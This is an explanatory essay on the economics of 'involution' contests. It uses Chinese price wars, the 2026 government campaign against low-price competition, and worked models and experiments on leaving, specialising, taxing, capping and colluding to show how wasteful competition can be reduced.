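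This fits signalling better than a simple contest for a fixed prize, in which each player puts in less effort as the number of rivals grows. But a city with more young lawyers probably has more partnerships too, so the prize may not have been fixed. The study also measured hours rather than achievements, so it can't show how much of the extra time was wasted.

Barlevy and Neal argue that the long hours may not be wasteful. In their model, new associates don't know whether they have the skills to be partners, and neither do their firms. Both find out by watching how associates handle their work, and they identify more of the people who can do the job when the workload is heavier. Good partners are so much more productive than merely competent lawyers that even a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would impose long hours to find them, despite the tiring work and many dismissals.

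Barlevy and Neal show that lawyers with about ten years' experience who leave private practice or the partnership track cut their hours considerably, although their hourly pay often rises. They interpret this as the end of an audition. The drop in hours fits the rat race explanation equally well, since lawyers who have stopped competing for a partnership no longer need to impress the partners. A firm could test the two explanations by reducing all its associates' workloads and seeing whether it went on to choose worse partners.

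### What a price war uses up

A price war can transfer money to customers without wasting effort, though it can feel much like an involution game to the companies, which lose money to keep those customers. Suppose five car makers each sell a million cars a year, and all cut their prices by 10,000 yuan. Their profits fall by 50 billion yuan and their customers save 50 billion yuan, with no extra steel or labour used. In the earlier formula, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the makers' loss is entirely a transfer to buyers.

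Lower prices may even create a benefit, because more people can afford a car. But if the price falls below the cost of building one more car, the result is a loss, because some buyers will take cars they value at less than the materials and labour used to build them.

A factory that nobody needs is much closer to the waste in the involution models. If five companies each build a plant to win a market that three plants could supply, the two extra plants use up land, steel and labour and may benefit buyers very little. Duplicated research can be wasteful for the same reason, although rival teams sometimes discover different things. Price wars and building races often occur in the same industry, but a government that wants to reduce waste should worry mainly about the building.

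Idle factories make price cuts attractive. Suppose a solar panel costs 70 in materials and labour, plus 30 for the factory when it runs at full capacity. At a price of 80, the company's accounts show a loss of 20 per panel. But the factory already exists, so each panel sold still contributes 10 towards its cost, and refusing the order would increase the loss. The low price results from building too many factories, a decision that may have been made years earlier.

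Whether lower prices count as a benefit also depends on whose welfare is counted. When Chinese companies sell cheap solar panels or cars abroad, part of the transfer from sellers to buyers goes to foreigners. A government that counts only its own citizens' welfare could reasonably see a loss even when the world as a whole gains.

### China's campaign against price wars

Chinese officials see the price wars themselves as harmful. In Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026), an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, said that irrational competition was disrupting production and could allow "bad money to drive out good". This could happen if buyers can't judge quality before they pay. A company that uses poorer materials can then undercut a better one and put it out of business,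 leaving buyers with worse products.

On 10 September 2026, Xinhua reported that the commission and the State Administration for Market Regulation had issued a notice on how to calculate costs in cases of suspected low-price dumping. Chinese law already prohibited such dumping but did not specify in detail how to calculate a company's costs. Under the notice, investigators should normally use the company's own cost of making the product. If they can't calculate this, they should use the industry average and allow prices somewhat below it.

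The preference for a company's own costs matters because it lets efficient companies charge less. The industry average is a riskier standard. If the average cost is 100 and companies may price up to 10% below it, a company that can make the product for 80 would still have to charge at least 90. Its customers would pay more, even though the company could charge less than 90 without selling at a loss.

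The notice is part of a wider campaign. People's Daily's *深入整治“内卷式”竞争 营造良好市场环境* (2026) says the government's annual work report lists capacity controls, product standards, price enforcement and quality supervision as tools against involution, along with stronger action against monopolies and unfair competition. In Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026), Shu Wei, a vice minister at the market regulator, promises cost investigations and price inspections of companies engaged in "malicious low-price competition". Shu also says officials will speed up revision of the Price Law between 2026 and 2030, study rules against unreasonably low prices, and guide industry associations in setting standards for calculating costs.

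Quality supervision can stop bad products from driving out good ones, and capacity controls can prevent unnecessary factories, but a minimum price does neither directly. If regulators made the solar company charge 100 instead of 80, it would probably sell fewer panels and leave more of its factory idle. At half capacity, the factory would cost 60 per panel instead of 30, so the company's full cost would rise to 130. If higher prices restored profits across the industry, they would also increase the prize, and companies might compete for it by building even more factories or spending more on advertising.

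### Too much competition or too few customers

Some economists think the campaign targets the wrong problem. Li Wei of the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business argues that weak domestic demand matters more than overcapacity (CKGSB Knowledge, *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China’s Domestic Demand Problem*). In Caixin's *产能过剩、反内卷与内需不足* (2026), Li adds that policies against overcapacity can change which goods make up China's trade surplus but not its total size.

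The reasoning is probably based on standard accounting, in which a country's external surplus equals its saving minus its investment. If officials restrict exports of solar panels but households and companies keep saving as much as before, the surplus will tend to reappear in other goods. Cutting unnecessary investment could even increase the surplus, unless saving falls too.

Sorensen makes a similar case in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition*, with figures from October 2026. Household consumption is 40% of GDP in China, 58% in Thailand, which is slightly poorer per person, and 49% on average in upper-middle-income countries. Sorensen blames policies that support industrial investment at households' expense. After the property bubble burst in 2021, the government directed subsidies, cheap credit and land to clean energy and advanced manufacturing. China can now make five to eight times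 as many solar panels as its own market is expected to need, and only three of its dozens of electric car brands made a profit in 2025.

China also exports solar panels, so the solar figure doesn't mean that most of the factories are idle. The weak profits are more informative, but they fit either diagnosis. Suppose five companies expect a market to be worth 100. In the basic contest they would invest 80 in total, and each would keep 4. If weak demand makes the market worth only 60, each loses 4, even though none competed harder than the theory predicts. Stronger demand would turn those losses back into profits. But the companies would still have used up 80% of the prize, and if they came to expect a market worth 200, they would invest 160.

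Weak demand could therefore explain why companies are losing money, but not why they invest so much to take customers from one another. Sorensen also notes that the consumption share has barely moved in two decades, so it can't by itself explain why the price wars have recently become so severe. The shift from property to manufacturing after 2021, which involved both lost demand and a government-sponsored building race, explains the timing better.

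Not everyone accepts that China has too little demand or too much capacity. The economist Cui Fan disputes common criticisms of China's subsidies and domestic demand, and says that being competitive shouldn't count as a fault (Jia and Yuan, 2026, *Cui Fan*). But weak demand is a mainstream concern among senior Chinese economists. At a September forum at Tsinghua University, they weighed investment, consumption, government borrowing and expansion abroad as possible responses (Gao, 2026, *China's Top Economic Advisers Debate the Next Growth Engine*).

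The latest price data don't settle the argument. Xinhua reports that producer prices (what factories charge) rose 0.4% in August 2026 after falling 0.7% in July, but doesn't say whether these are monthly or annual changes. Prices would rise if the campaign were working, but also if demand were recovering. The National Bureau of Statistics partly credited demand from industrial upgrading, which is different from household spending. Higher prices also don't necessarily mean higher profits, because companies may be paying more for materials.

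Comparing industries would be more informative. If weak household demand is the main problem, profits should also be low in consumer industries that received few subsidies and attracted few new companies. If the building race is the main problem, losses should be concentrated in industries where local governments and banks financed many competing plants.

Another test is what happens after regulators push prices up. If companies then sell much less and their warehouses fill up, they were short of customers. If weaker companies close and the remaining factories run closer to capacity, there were probably too many competitors. A rise in household incomes would be even more revealing if it increased sales and profits. The diagnosis of weak demand would look right if companies responded by using the factories they already have. If they instead built more factories to win the new customers, stronger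 demand would have enlarged the prize without ending the involution.

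## Whether players can leave, specialise or be restrained

Any remedy for the waste in an involution game has to change the players' shares, the prize, the cost of effort or what people get if they don't compete. Lying flat, the best-known response to involution in China, belongs to the last group and means doing the bare minimum or giving up on the competition. Asia Society describes the phrase as shorthand for a feeling that people can no longer reach or maintain what an adequate life requires.

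### Leaving the competition

Modellers can add a third strategy to the involution game, lying flat, which means putting in nothing and winning nothing. In the five-player game with efforts of 1 or 2 and a prize of 12, everyone chooses high effort and keeps 0.40. Nobody would lie flat instead, because that yields zero. Players would lie flat only if life outside the competition were worth more than 0.40 to them.

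Suppose lying flat is worth 1.40, which is what each player would keep if all five held back. In a large population randomly sorted into groups of five, about 30% then lie flat and the rest still use high effort. Low effort doesn't return, because it still earns less on average than high effort. Those who stay have fewer rivals, so they also keep 1.40 on average. Everyone is therefore as well off as if all had held back, even though most still use high effort. If lying flat is worth only 0.60, about 8% choose it.

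In an involution game, each player who leaves frees part of the prize for the others, so staying becomes more attractive and players stop leaving. Quitting a prisoner's dilemma frees nothing for the others, and *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020) finds that when players meet at random and play once, all of them leave if leaving brings even a tiny payoff.

The same thing happens when players can choose any level of effort. Suppose five identical players can compete for a prize of 100 under Tullock's basic rule, and each can see how many others are staying.

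| Value of leaving | Players who stay | Effort each | Total effort | Payoff to those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 16.0 | 80.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 18.8 | 75.0 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

A better alternative reduces total effort, but the people who remain work harder than before. An observer who looked only at them might conclude that involution was getting worse.

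When players differ in ability, the weaker ones leave first. How much this helps depends on how the competition divides the prize. Suppose two strong players and three weak ones share a prize of 100 in proportion to effort, and a unit of effort costs a strong player 1 and a weak player 1.25. If a player can get 6 by leaving, all three weak players leave. The strong players raise their effort from about 21 to 25 each, but the total cost of competing falls from 76 to 50.

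Dividing the prize by rank can remove this benefit. Che and Gale (1998) note in *Caps on Political Lobbying* that when the highest bid takes everything, only the two people who value the prize most bid anything. The others spend nothing, so their leaving doesn't reduce the waste. An alternative restrains this kind of contest only if the strongest competitors might take it. If two equal rivals for a prize of 100 can each take a job worth 20 instead, and neither knows whether the other has entered, each competes 80% of the time. Their average total spending falls from 100 to 64. A good second-choice university would therefore do more to reduce competition in an entrance exam than better prospects for pupils who had no chance of a top place.

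These calculations assume that people compare competing with leaving, as Nash players do. But people who care about finishing ahead may stay even at a loss, and others enter when they would do better staying out, as many students did in the experiment on entry. Moving to a different competition doesn't count as leaving either. Li and colleagues write that migration "merely relocates competition" unless the gaps between places shrink.

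### Specialising in part of the field

A restaurant that can't win by offering more dishes might do better by selling only noodles. *Involution game with specialization strategy* models this by splitting the prize into two equal parts. Generalists divide their effort equally between the parts, and specialists put all of it into one. The 2,500 players are on the usual grid and share each part under the exponential rule.

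If both types spend the same total, specialists nearly always take over once that total is more than about a tenth of the social temperature κ, which sets how evenly the rule divides the prize. When the total is a much smaller fraction of κ, the two types earn almost the same, and either can spread by chance. A larger prize makes the change between these outcomes more abrupt.

Write E for each player's total effort and x for exp(E/2κ). If a group has g generalists and s specialists in each part, a specialist's lead over a generalist is

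(M/2)(x − 1)² / (s(x² + 1) + gx).

This is positive whenever effort is positive. The paper's own formula omits the weight that specialists keep in the part they neglect, but it has the same sign. Suppose each part is worth 10, κ is 1 and five generalists each put in 2, so each keeps 2. If one of them specialises, that player wins 4.05 from one part and 0.84 from the other, and keeps 2.89. The other four each drop to 1.78. With κ at 20, specialising would gain the player less than 0.01.

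The exponential rule produces this advantage by rewarding concentrated effort. It also gives the specialist a share of the part where they make no effort. Under Tullock's basic rule, the same player would win a third of one part and none of the other, so their winnings would fall from 4 to 3.33. Whether specialising is worthwhile may therefore depend more on how customers or judges respond to effort than on how fierce the competition is.

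Spending also matters when it differs between the two types. In the simulations, specialists generally do better when shares respond very strongly to effort (κ = 0.1). When shares hardly respond (κ = 20 or more), the type that spends less tends to win. At κ = 10, generalists who spend less than specialists do better when the prize is small, but specialists can do better when it is large.

The paper suggests this could help explain the division of labour, including why most restaurants on Chinese delivery platforms sell only certain kinds of food. But the model leaves out the usual economic reason for specialising, which is that people get better at what they do most. Without that, specialising at equal effort doesn't help the group. If all five players in the example specialise, they still spend 10 between them to compete for 20.

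Specialisation can reduce waste if it leaves fewer rivals in each field. Suppose four players compete for two prizes of 50 under Tullock's basic rule. If all four compete for both prizes, they spend 75 in total and keep 6.25 each. If two compete only for one prize and two only for the other, they spend 50 in total and keep 12.50 each. However, each specialist would gain about 4 by entering the other field as well, so the arrangement lasts only if something keeps them out, such as a licence requirement or years of training.

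### Changing the cost, the prize or the sharing rule

Governments, schools and employers can also change the rules for everyone. The table shows several ways to do this in the same contest, with two identical players, a prize of 100 and, unless stated otherwise, r = 1.

| Change | Effort each | Total effort | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 50 | 25.0 |
| 100% tax on effort, revenue lost | 12.5 | 25 | 25.0 |
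| 100% tax on effort, revenue returned | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Cap of 10 on effort | 10.0 | 20 | 40.0 |
| Prize cut to 60 | 15.0 | 30 | 15.0 |
| Half the prize split equally | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Less responsive rule (r = 0.5) | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |

Under the 100% tax, a player pays one unit of tax for each unit of effort. Effort halves, but each player still gives up 25, half in effort and half in tax. The benefit is the revenue, which is 25 from the two players together. If the government returns it as a fixed payment of 12.5 to each player, each ends up with 37.5. If the "tax" is really an extra burden, such as a longer application form, nobody receives the 25 and the total waste stays at 50.

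The effect of the tax also depends on how the government returns the money. If it splits the revenue equally between the two players, each gets back half of their own tax. The effective tax rate is then half the stated rate, and effort falls only to 16.7.

A tax can work without raising any money if it applies only to effort above a certain level. In the five-player game with a prize of 12, the most anyone can gain by going from low to high effort is 0.60. If the second unit of effort were taxed at slightly more than that, everyone would stay at low effort, receive 1.40 and pay no tax. But the tax collector would have to see the effort, which is easier with advertising budgets than with hours of study at home.

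Cutting the prize also reduces waste, but it makes the players poorer unless the 40 that was cut goes to something they value. Splitting the prize more evenly avoids this problem. If each player is guaranteed 25 and they compete only for the remaining 50, they put in half as much effort and still share the full 100. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) notes that equilibrium spending is zero when all prizes are equal.

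A flatter prize may attract more competitors, as sharing did in the entry experiment. A less responsive rule makes it harder to pick out the better candidate, which is a drawback if it matters who gets the university place or the contract.

Most of these changes also work if players copy whoever is ahead. Such players put in an effort of 50 instead of 25 before any change, and the tax, the flatter prize and the less responsive rule each cut that in half. A taste for winning is harder to deal with. If winning is worth an extra 40 to each player, they put in 35, and cutting the prize from 100 to 60 reduces this by 29%, compared with 40% when players care only about the prize. The cap holds effort to 10 whatever the players' motives, so it looks like the safest remedy.

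### How a cap can raise total spending

Che and Gale show that a cap on bids can increase total spending when competitors are unequal. In their model, two lobbyists bid for a political prize such as a government contract. The higher bidder wins, and both lobbyists pay what they bid.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger lobbyist and 50 to the weaker one. Without a cap, the stronger lobbyist could guarantee a win by bidding just over 50, since the weaker one would never bid that much. This discourages the weaker lobbyist, who bids nothing half the time, so the stronger one can often win with a low bid. On average, the stronger lobbyist spends 25 and the weaker one 12.5.

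With a cap of 24, the stronger lobbyist can no longer outbid a rival who bids the maximum. The weaker one can now pay 24 for an even chance of a prize worth 50, an average profit of 1, so both bid the full 24.

| Cap | Total spending | Stronger lobbyist's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 75% |
| 30 | 37.5 | 75% |
| 24 | 48.0 | 50% |
| 15 | 30.0 | 50% |

In this example, any cap between 18.75 and 25 raises total spending. With any cap below 25, the lobbyist who values the prize less wins it half the time, instead of a quarter of the time. That might be an improvement if this lobbyist represents a large group, such as consumers, whose members each leave the lobbying to others, so that the group seems to care less than it does.

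A low cap can also bring in new competitors. Suppose a third lobbyist values the prize at 48 and bids nothing when there is no cap. With a cap of 15, a one-in-three chance of winning is worth 16 to this lobbyist, so all three bid 15 and total spending is 45 instead of 30.

The result depends on the highest bid always winning. Under Tullock's basic rule, the two original lobbyists would spend a total of 33.3. A cap of 15 would raise the weaker lobbyist's spending from 11.1 to 12.4, but total spending would still fall to 27.4. The result also depends on the politician's own views. Pastine and Pastine (2006) let the politician prefer one lobbyist's position, and find that tightening a binding cap always reduces expected contributions.

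Real caps are often less strict than the one in the model. Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein objected that a cap has no effect if lobbyists can exceed it at a price. Che and Gale (2006), in a reply also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, agree that a fine leaves total costs unchanged, because lobbyists care how much they pay, not how much of it is a fine. But Che and Gale show that the total can rise if the cap weakens the stronger side's advantage. For example, a limit on money may force a good fundraiser to compete in a more expensive way but hardly affect a lobbyist who relies on personal effort.

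A common problem with limits on competition is that players shift their effort to whatever the limits don't cover. If a company bans weekend work, its employees may stay later on Fridays, and China's rules against pricing below cost may lead companies to advertise more.

The evidence that caps raise spending in practice is weak. Real spending on US congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after Congress limited contributions. Che and Gale say this fits their model but doesn't prove it, because other things changed too and donors had ways around the limits. More spending doesn't always mean more waste, because a campaign contribution that benefits the politician is partly a transfer.

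### Agreeing to hold back

Competitors who meet repeatedly might not need anyone to restrain them. Suppose the two players competing for 100 agree to put in almost nothing and keep 50 each. Either could break the agreement with a small effort and take nearly the whole prize. But if the other then went back to the Nash effort of 25 for good, both would keep only 25 in every later round.

If δ is the probability that there will be another round, holding back is worthwhile when

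50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 25δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least two thirds. For n players under Tullock's basic rule, the requirement is n/(n + 1), so the players must expect the competition to last at least n + 1 rounds. That is three rounds for two players, six for five and 21 for twenty. A less ambitious agreement is easier to keep. If the two players agree on an effort of 5 each, δ needs to be only about 0.43, because breaking the agreement gains much less.

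Players also have to be able to see when somebody has broken the agreement, and they can't know which round will be the last. If they do know, everyone competes in that round because nobody can retaliate later. Since everyone will compete in the last round anyway, players have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Such restraint therefore seems possible for two shops that expect to be neighbours for years, but not for students preparing for one entrance exam.

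*Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2021) tested whether people hold back against familiar rivals. Its 180 participants bid for a prize of 180 in groups of two or three. Some kept the same opponents for 25 periods, and others got new ones at random each period. Keeping the same opponents lowered bids in groups of two but made no difference in groups of three.

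Baik and colleagues' explanation is that two players can punish and reward each other precisely, because a high bid hurts only the rival who deserves it. With three players, it also hurts the one who was holding back. But even the fixed pairs bid more than the equilibrium amount on average, so they reduced their overbidding but did not reach the low effort that a successful agreement would bring.

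Other experiments are less encouraging. *Reputational Concerns in Repeated Rent-Seeking Contests* (Fallucchi and Renner, 2016) found no successful collusion between fixed opponents, whether or not they could see what their rivals spent and earned. Participants who saw only their own earnings competed harder against fixed opponents than against changing ones. They spent more when they were winning less often than their rivals, even if they would have been better off not competing. Fallucchi and Renner think these participants wanted status or dominance. The reanalyses of the experiments that Sheremeta pooled found that keeping the same opponents had no significant effect.

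The theory of repeated play predicts no collusion when everyone knows when the contest will end, as Baik's participants did, so these results don't refute it. A better test is an experiment in which chance decides whether there will be another round. Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth (2018) ran one in *Indefinitely Repeated Contests* and initially reported that a longer expected future did not reduce spending. The published version finds that it did, but that the effect weakened as participants gained experience. It also finds lower spending than in contests of the same expected length with a fixed end. The direction of these effects fits the theory, but because the effect of a longer expected future fades with experience, it gives little reason to expect lasting restraint.

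Holding back is also harder for real rivals because winning once often makes it easier to win again. Deck, Dorobiala and Jindapon let the winner of each contest carry over part of their spending to the next. In theory, this should have had little effect on total spending, but in their experiment spending rose. A shop that gains regular customers, or a student whose good school helps them into a good university, has a similar advantage. Their rivals therefore have more to lose by holding back, even for one round.
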